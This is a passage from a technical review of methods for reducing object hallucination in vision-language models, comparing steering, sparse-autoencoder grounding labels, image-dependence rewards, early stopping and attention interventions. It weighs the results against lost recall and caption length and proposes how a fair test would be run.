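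Reducing the image's influence could help if the vision encoder mistakes a tap for a lamp, because the model's learned association between kitchen sinks and taps could correct the error. COCO also shows mostly ordinary scenes, where such associations are often right. Wu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Another possibility is that the directions do not measure reliance on the image very well. The best signs depend on the task as well as the model. LLaVA-1.5 did best on captions when pushed towards stored knowledge (α = −2), but on POPE when pushed equally hard towards the image (α = +2). Qwen-VL's best sign on the text axis also flipped between the two tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a POPE question names an object for the model to look for, while a caption request does not.

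The POPE results are also hard to reconcile with the names of the directions. We can calculate how often each model said "yes" to absent objects from the published accuracy and F1 in the adversarial setting. Steering LLaVA-1.5 towards the image on both axes raised this rate from 8 to 16 percent, while steering InstructBLIP towards stored knowledge lowered it from 45 to 22 percent. We would expect the reverse, because the adversarial objects are those that stored knowledge makes likely. The directions may also change something simpler, such as the model's tendency to say "yes".

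With 161 examples and 4,096 weights to fit in each layer, many directions would fit about equally well. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that they are independent controls, but two badly estimated directions would usually be nearly perpendicular too. Adding each direction while the model processes new conflict images, and counting how often it follows the image, would show whether the labels are right. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from trying several signs and strengths and keeping the best.

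The full method reduces hallucinations, whatever the directions represent. The researchers chose the signs and strengths using separate COCO images, and they scored only the first 64 tokens of each caption to rule out an effect of length.

| Model | C_S (%), full captions | C_S (%), first 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 → 35.8 | 43.4 → 30.8 |
| Shikra | 61.0 → 44.0 | 41.8 → 32.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8 → 38.0 | 30.4 → 28.4 |
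| InstructBLIP | 52.6 → 36.0 | 38.6 → 28.2 |

Object F1, which also penalizes leaving real objects out of a caption, rose slightly for all four models on full captions. The baseline uses greedy decoding, so reduced sampling randomness cannot explain the gains. Qwen-VL's gain almost disappeared when only the first 64 tokens were scored. That may be partly by design, because γ weakens the steering early in a caption.

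With greedy decoding in these experiments, unmodified LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 31.1 percent of its AMBER responses, compared with 48.1 percent in the CEI experiments and 51.0 percent with sampling in the SHARP experiments. CEI's 25.0 percent would be a much smaller improvement over 31.1 percent than over 48.1 percent. CAS reached 17.2 percent, although the share of real objects mentioned fell from 49.4 to 46.7 percent.

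These experiments suggest that more visual influence is not always better. Steering towards the image helped LLaVA-1.5 but could make Qwen-VL worse. Yu and colleagues also compared attention to the image and found no general neglect of it in hallucinated answers. *See Only When Needed* (2026) likewise rejects a constant boost and bases its attention method on a "non-interference principle". But CAS has no rule that predicts the right sign, so developers have to find it for each model and task using annotated images. The evidence so far covers four models from 2023.

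### Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders: internal features as training labels

Many developers reduce hallucinations through preference training. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, mark one as better, and train the model to make the better one more probable relative to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common form. Another language model often judges which response is better, and if it favors a style of writing, the trained model will learn that style.

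Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, demonstrated this with 96 answers from LLaVA-1.5. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave the altered answers higher scores, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. In an existing set of preference pairs with judges' labels, the preferred responses had 1.48 times as many hedging phrases as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5 hedged 2.3 times as often as before. (A judge may have some reason to treat a hedged false claim as less serious than a confident one, but a correct claim shouldn't gain from hedging.)

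Their alternative takes labels from the model's own hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original h. A feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise. One feature, for example, responds both to pictures of zebras and to the word "zebra".

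Liang and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each VLM, at its middle layer, and divided its features into three banks. Only image tokens can activate the first bank, only text tokens can activate the second, and both can activate the third, shared bank. The text bank can therefore capture patterns such as hedging. An additional training term makes each feature in the shared bank respond similarly to an image and its matching text.

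The grounding score uses only the shared bank:

grounding = |S_V ∩ S_T| / |S_T|

S_T is the set of shared features that the response activates, and S_V is the set that the image activates. Suppose two captions of the kitchen each activate ten shared features. If the image also activates nine of the first caption's features but only seven of the second's, the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, and the first becomes the preferred response. Across 500 COCO images, real objects had significantly more of this support than invented ones in all three models.

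The researchers then compared DPO on these labels with DPO on labels from a language-model judge. They did this with pairs from VLFeedback, a dataset of responses by 12 other models, and separately with pairs that each model had generated itself. C_S is measured on COCO captions. Coverage, measured on AMBER, is the share of real objects that the model mentions. Each cell shows the result for the judge's labels first, then the result for the grounding score's labels.

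| Model | C_S (%), other models' responses | Coverage (%) | C_S (%), own responses | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.0 / 29.0 | 54.3 / 48.0 | 49.8 / 33.4 | 50.8 / 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.6 / 36.6 | 54.8 / 49.6 | 45.6 / 34.8 | 50.8 / 52.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 38.0 / 29.8 | 71.2 / 72.5 | 37.4 / 27.4 | 70.8 / 71.1 |

The grounding score gave a lower C_S than the judge's labels in every comparison. With other models' responses, both LLaVA models also mentioned fewer real objects, so some of their improvement may come from saying less. Liang and colleagues link this to length, because the two responses in a VLFeedback pair differ more in length than two responses by the same model. With the models' own responses, C_S was 10 to 16 points lower than with the judge's labels, and coverage was slightly higher. These results are the better evidence, and they include InternVL3,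 a newer model whose C_S had worsened from 34.4 percent after training on the judge's labels.

The score counts a feature as supported if a single image token activates it, and does not check each claim separately. A kitchen photograph might therefore activate a general kitchen feature that also supports a false mention of a kettle. The autoencoders were trained on LLaVA's machine-written training conversations, and any invented details there could weaken the match between visual and textual features. The experiments cover only objects, so it is unclear whether the score works for attributes and relations.

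### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

A more direct approach is to change the image during training and reward the model if its answer changes accordingly. Liang and colleagues tested one such method, mDPO from 2024, which adds comparisons between images to the usual comparisons between responses, so that the model learns to find a good response more probable with the right image. With the judge's labels, switching from DPO to mDPO lowered C_S from 52.0 to 45.2 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B but raised it from 38.0 to 40.0 percent for InternVL3. With the grounding score's labels, the switch made both models worse, so the benefits of the two signals are evidently not additive. In the mirage experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a similar loss did little by itself.

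Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DSPO*, apply the idea to recognising the emotion that an image conveys. A model can easily choose a plausible emotion and then invent visual details to justify it. They require Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw a box around its evidence before it lists several candidate emotions. The training procedure then masks the box and measures how far the probability p of each candidate falls:

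drop = (p − p_masked) × (1 − box area / image area)

If masking a box that covers a quarter of the image lowers the probability of "contentment" from 0.7 to 0.3, the drop of 0.4 is multiplied by 0.75, the fraction of the image outside the box, to give a score of 0.30. The average score over the candidates is part of the reward. Weighting by area keeps the model from boxing the whole image, which would make almost any answer depend on the box.

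The drops also act as weights in a second reward, which favours a range of emotions that people might plausibly feel. Candidates that do not depend on the box receive less credit under this reward. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with high total rewards more likely.

The gains appeared mainly on unfamiliar data. When Ye and colleagues trained the model on one emotion dataset and tested it on others, average accuracy was 60.9 percent, versus 54.2 percent for EMO-R3, an earlier method in which the model reflects on its own answers. On the dataset used for training, the two methods were almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.1 percent. The headline gain of 10.8 percent is relative and corresponds to 5.8 percentage points in a second setup, with more sampled answers per question. These figures are for the full method, so they do not isolate the effect of masking.

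A large drop shows that the answer depends on the boxed region, which is close to the definition of grounding, but it doesn't show that the model has interpreted the region correctly. The reward is also poorly suited to claims that something is absent. If the correct answer to "Is there a kettle?" is "no", the evidence is the whole photograph, and a box around the whole photograph earns zero reward.

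## What the interventions cost in fluency, detail and accuracy

Most of the methods so far weaken the influence of text, but a model relies on text to identify its task, complete words (after "refriger", only "ator" makes sense) and connect "it" to a sink mentioned in the previous sentence. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, estimated each input token's influence by calculating how strongly a small change in it would affect the scores for the next word. In one answer from mPLUG-Owl2, the image had little influence on punctuation and word endings but more on the names of objects. Strengthening the image's influence equally at every token could therefore disrupt words that the image doesn't help predict.

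Context also helps the model interpret a blurred or half-hidden object. Suppose a user asks about a kitchen, and the photograph shows a pale upright shape that a wardrobe would produce twice as often as a refrigerator would. If kitchens contain refrigerators 50 times as often as wardrobes, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a refrigerator = 1/2 × 50 = 25 to 1

A model that ignored the context would call it a wardrobe. (These numbers are invented.)

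### Fewer errors in a worse caption

Suppose an image shows eight objects. One caption names six of them and two that aren't there, while another names only four of them.

| | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects named | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| False objects named | 2 | 0 |
| C_I | 25% | 0% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| F1 | 75% | 67% |

The second caption has a perfect C_I, but its F1 is lower because it leaves out half of the image. If the mistakes in the first caption come late, the model could produce the second one by stopping after the fourth object, without using the image any better.

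*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that captioning tests do not control for length, so a change in verbosity alone can shift CHAIR scores. Question-answering tests with short answers are less affected because they implicitly control for length.

### How a model decides to stop

A model ends its answer by generating a special end token. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, studied when LLaVA-1.5 does this. Adding noise to the image made the end token more probable. Joining a second, random image to the first or hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption made it less probable. Yue and colleagues concluded that the model compares what it has written with what it can recognise in the image. They argue that very detailed training captions train it to keep writing after it has described everything it can recognise.

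The remedy changes the training loss by leaving the end token out of the softmax wherever a training caption continues. Training therefore no longer penalises the model for assigning probability to the end token at those points.

| Model | Caption length | C_S (%) | C_I (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 101 → 80 | 50.0 → 40.2 | 15.4 → 12.3 | 77.1 → 75.7 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 87 → 62 | 38.0 → 27.0 | 11.1 → 9.8 | 66.3 → 66.6 |
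| LLaVA-7B | 58 → 40 | 35.4 → 27.0 | 13.8 → 13.2 | 64.8 → 57.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 lost little correct detail as its error rate fell. About 72 percent of the objects it stopped mentioning were false, compared with about 27 percent of all the objects in its original captions. The older LLaVA-7B did much worse. Its C_I hardly changed, so each object it named was nearly as likely to be false as before, and its C_S fell mainly because its captions named fewer objects.

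Yue and colleagues also tried cutting captions short and adding a length penalty. Both reduced hallucinations, but they either helped less or lowered recall more than the new training loss did. None of this helped with yes/no questions, where LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE stayed at about 86.

### Early stopping as a yardstick

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, turned early stopping into a test of other methods. The study compares the original LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public versions that developers had trained on preference pairs to reduce hallucination. Lee added a constant b to the end token's logit in the original model. With greedy decoding, this cuts the ordinary caption at the first step where

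ℓ(end token) + b ≥ ℓ(most likely other token)

One run therefore gives the caption for every positive value of b. Lee chose the value at which the original model's recall matched that of a trained version, then compared the two models' C_I.

For example, RLAIF-V training lowered the model's C_I from 14.4 to 3.4 percent and its recall from 80.5 to 68.4 percent. When the original model stopped early enough to have the same recall, its C_I was about 7.6 percent, so early stopping reproduced 61 percent of the improvement. The last two columns show this share when Lee matched recall and when Lee matched length.

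| Version | C_I (%) | Recall (%) | Words | Share at equal recall (%) | Share at equal length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 61 | 0 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 77 | 14 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 86 | 22 |

The fourth version improved too little for a reliable estimate. On another 500 COCO images, the shares at equal recall were 58, 61 and 74 percent.

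Controlling for caption length misses most of the effect because a long caption can still name few objects. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but named an average of only 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. The extra words may describe colours or atmosphere, which CHAIR does not score.

Lee made the trained models write longer captions by lowering the end token's logit, but the three versions in the table recovered only 2 to 9 percent of their lost recall. Between 94 and 96 percent of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption.

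The shares show that saying less could have produced much of the same improvement, but they do not prove that training mostly taught the models to say less. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost little coverage, early stopping reproduced only 20 percent of its improvement. RLAIF-V also kept a C_I advantage of more than four points at equal recall on both sets of COCO images, so its training apparently also did something more useful.

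### Recall under six interventions

Methods that intervene while the model runs show a similar trade-off. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six of these methods on three models. One of the six was CEI, which Fazli had helped to develop. The table shows the methods' caption results for LLaVA-1.5. The last column combines recall and 100 − C_I into an F1 score, which is approximate because C_I counts repeated mentions.

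| Method | C_S (%) | C_I (%) | Recall (%) | Length (tokens) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.6 | 14.8 | 79.6 | 88 | 82.3 |
| VCD | 53.8 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 102 | 82.0 |
| M3ID | 56.2 | 15.7 | 82.2 | 94 | 83.2 |
| AGLA | 55.2 | 14.7 | 78.2 | 101 | 81.6 |
| CAAC | 38.2 | 12.1 | 74.4 | 78 | 80.6 |
| CEI | 31.0 | 9.5 | 68.6 | 75 | 78.0 |
| AFTER | 39.6 | 10.5 | 76.5 | 97 | 82.5 |

CEI has the best C_S but the worst F1, because its recall fell by 11 points. M3ID, a form of contrastive decoding, has the worst C_S and the best F1. Across the seven rows, C_S and recall have a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is 0.79 for InstructBLIP and 0.73 for LLaVA-NeXT.

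Methods differ in how much recall they lose, despite the correlation across methods. AFTER, which edits the outputs of selected attention heads, lowered LLaVA-1.5's C_S by seven points and its recall by three, while making captions longer. Fazli and colleagues state that no method reduced hallucinations while improving informativeness, but CAAC lowered LLaVA-NeXT's C_S from 33.0 to 30.0 percent without reducing recall.

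On AMBER, with greedy decoding as the baseline, CEI's improvement was much smaller than in its original study. It lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that contained hallucinations from 31.3 to 25.7 percent.

Some methods include early stopping as an explicit step, so its effect is easy to isolate. Wang and colleagues strengthen the image's influence and, when predicting nouns, suppress the image tokens most closely linked to objects the caption has already named. They also end the caption once the image's share of influence falls below a threshold.

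| Model | C_S (%): original | Without early stopping | With early stopping | Recall (%): original | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 41.0 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.8 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59.2 | 52.3 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 74.9 |

The changes to visual influence both reduced errors and raised recall, which is good evidence of better grounding. But early stopping produced at least half of the drop in C_S for every model, and it lowered recall by two to three points.

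### A stronger intervention and shorter captions

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) selected 32 heads whose attention to the image dropped when the model named false objects and whose removal most affected the probability of false words. They trained a small adapter (a set of additional weights) for these heads and lowered the scores of object words whenever the heads' attention to the image was low.

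On 400 COCO images, C_S fell from 37.0 to 23.0 percent, but captions also shrank from 61 to 30 words and recall fell from 78 to 70 percent. The adapter probably learned to write shorter captions because its training data used short human-written captions as the preferred responses.

To check whether length explained the result, Sandhu and colleagues gave both models the same token limit.

| Token limit | Original C_S (%) | Original words | Modified C_S (%) | Modified words |
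|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 | 50 | 21.5 | 28 |
| 80 | 36.5 | 61 | 23.0 | 30 |
| 128 | 51.3 | 84 | 21.5 | 44 |

They argue that the reduction is not just an effect of truncation, since it persists at every limit. But the modified model's captions are always much shorter. The original model's C_S falls by about seven points for every ten words removed. If that trend continued down to 30 words, its C_S would be around 14 percent, lower than the modified model's. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why comparing the models at the same limit does not control for caption length.

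Sandhu and colleagues also varied the strength of the adapter. Penalising object words lowered C_S at every strength, including zero. They did not report how recall changed across these strengths, so the sweep does not show when reducing errors further would lose too much recall.

### Fluency, reasoning and delay

The evidence on fluency is mostly anecdotal. For one kitchen photograph, Sandhu and colleagues' method removed a false oven from the caption and kept the refrigerator and sink, but the caption read less smoothly. PAI made captions repetitive, and so did Fox's altered run when used alone. Counting repeated phrases and asking people to rate captions at several intervention strengths would measure the loss of fluency.

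To test reasoning and general knowledge, Fazli and colleagues used MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions filtered to exclude those that models could answer from the text alone. The clearest loss was in InstructBLIP's overall accuracy, which fell from 32.0 percent to 28.3 percent with CEI and 28.5 percent with VCD, but rose to 33.8 percent with AGLA. In fine-grained perception, 12 of the 18 combinations of model and method lost more than one point, and only two gained more than one.

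These scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so small differences mean little. Each category has 250 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about three points. All six methods share one baseline per model, so a baseline that was high by chance would make them all look harmful. With AGLA, LLaVA-1.5's science score fell from 25.2 to 14.8 percent, well below chance. A change in which answer letter the model prefers could explain this drop better than a loss of knowledge.

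Wang and colleagues report that VCD doubled the time per question on POPE from 191 to 383 milliseconds, and that their own method took 385. Calculating influence with integrated gradients instead took more than 20 seconds on mPLUG-Owl2.

Methods that avoid a full second run can be much faster. Fa, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *One Token, Two Fates*, add information from an altered copy of the image to the hidden states and steer them using a direction calculated at the start of the answer. This increased running time by only 6 percent and raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy on COCO from 84.8 to 86.8 percent. They also found that simply combining PAI with VCD brought no improvement, so using two interventions together may increase the delay without adding any benefit.

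### Acting only when the model is uncertain

If text is useful for most words, an intervention should leave most words alone. *See Only When Needed* argues that strengthening the image everywhere also amplifies irrelevant regions and harms fluency. Its method, Context-aware Attention Intervention (CAI), is designed to select which image regions to strengthen and when.

To select regions, CAI compares the current token's hidden state at the lowest layer with each image token. It scales both vectors to a length of one, takes their dot product and converts it into a weight with the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

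wᵢ = σ(v̂ᵢ · ĥ)

s̃ᵢ = sᵢ + wᵢ |sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the attention score of image token i before the softmax. The second line is PAI's formula with a separate strength for each image token. A dot product of unit vectors lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. An unrelated patch still gets 0.5, the strength PAI applies to every patch in LLaVA. As printed, the formula therefore selects regions only weakly.

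CAI intervenes more selectively, acting only in deep layers and only when the previous layer's prediction has an entropy above a threshold γ. In *See Only When Needed*, words for objects that weren't in the image, such as "traffic light", had higher entropy in these layers than words for objects that were, while words such as "the" had low entropy. On MME, CAI intervened on 7 to 39 percent of tokens, depending on the layer.

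CAI can also subtract a text-only prediction:

p_adj = λ p(with image) − (λ − 1) p(text only)

In tests on one set of POPE questions, accuracy peaked with a starting layer of 27 (out of 32), γ = 0.1 and λ = 3. The entropy threshold γ is low at 0.1, because with two possible words and natural logarithms, entropy exceeds it when the less likely word has a probability of just over 2 percent. The main results include the same questions, so some of the gain there may come from tuning.

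The next table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5. The POPE column is an average over the A-OKVQA questions.

| Method | C_S (%) | POPE accuracy (%) | MME-Hall | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 56.6 | 74.8 | 588 | 90 |
| VCD | 59.6 | 75.9 | 603 | 215 |
| PAI, attention only | 54.8 | 74.6 | 582 | 91 |
| CAI, attention only | 43.6 | 77.1 | 608 | 92 |
| PAI, with subtraction | 54.0 | 75.8 | 603 | 124 |
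| CAI, with subtraction | 39.6 | 83.7 | 660 | 131 |

The attention-only rows are the best evidence for selective timing. CAI lowered C_S by 13 points, while PAI lowered it by less than two, and both added almost the same delay. Running CAI with a constant weight of 0.5 would show whether choosing regions helps.

Although described as "optional", the subtraction matters for yes/no questions, since attention alone accounts for only 2.3 of the 8.9 points gained on POPE. CAI's subtraction is far stronger than PAI's, which subtracts only 0.1 times the text-only prediction, so the last two rows are not a fair comparison of the attention methods.

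*See Only When Needed* also proves that a small intervention changes attention only slightly. The proof covers only how attention moves among image tokens, but the method also takes attention away from text when it raises the image's scores, and that is the change most likely to affect fluency. The experiments do not measure fluency or report recall or caption length, so they do not show whether CAI avoids the costs that motivated it.

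CAI's one known weakness is that it can miss confident hallucinations. In one caption, the model hallucinated a plane, but its entropy stayed below the threshold, so CAI did not intervene. A strong language prior can cause this kind of error.

The method transferred to a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which uses full attention in only eight of its 32 layers. Intervening in the deepest of these lowered C_S from 36.2 to 29.8 percent, while PAI raised it to 37.2 percent.

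Other selective methods use different signals. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) locates visual evidence in two parallel ways and examines only the regions where they disagree. *Conscious Gaze* (Bu, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) also adapts attention as the model writes. *GEASS* (2026) varies how much the model relies on its own caption, because the caption's usefulness depended on the question. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-3B its own caption as extra context lowered its accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual and language errors, by nearly ten points.

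### A fair test

A fair test would use the same decoding rule for the original and modified models, preferably greedy decoding, since sampling weakens the baseline. For yes/no questions, it would also test the original model with a constant shift towards "yes" or "no". Lee found that such a shift reproduced the POPE accuracy of each of the four trained versions to within 0.8 points.

For captions, the test would report recall alongside the error rate and use early stopping to compare the modified and original models at equal recall. A second comparison, at equal caption length, would reveal methods that pad captions with repetition. Running both comparisons at several intervention strengths would produce a curve for each method, which would avoid comparing a weak setting of one method with a strong setting of another.

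The test should also include a random intervention of the same size. Sandhu and colleagues trained an adapter on randomly chosen heads in the same layers and got a C_S of 40.0 percent, no better than without an adapter. Training on the selected heads gave 10.0 percent. The choice of heads clearly mattered, but the selected heads may control how much the model generates as well as how it uses the image, so this comparison should also include recall and length.

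Lee tested a way of restoring lost detail to a trained model's captions. The method takes the objects that only the original model mentioned and adds the ones it named most confidently to the trained model's caption. Adding objects at random instead gave about the same recall, but the rate of false objects was 1.6 to 3.8 points higher, so confidence did help to select real objects. Even so, more than half of the objects that the method added to the RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR captions were false.

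Tests should include both questions where the prior is right and questions where it is wrong, scored separately. In an invented example, a method corrects 10 percent of the answers where the prior had misled the model but spoils 5 percent of those where the prior was right. The method looks like an improvement on a benchmark made up only of misleading cases. But if the prior is right for 900 of 1,000 everyday questions, the method corrects 10 answers and spoils 45. Both groups should include blurred images, because a correct prior helps most with these and a wrong one does the most damage.

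Finally, the test should use current models, with settings chosen on separate data. The best steering direction differed even among older models, and an intervention that does no harm in one model can reduce accuracy in another. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, VCD left LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on adversarial POPE unchanged at 80.9 percent but lowered the newer InternVL2's from 85.8 to 83.2 percent.
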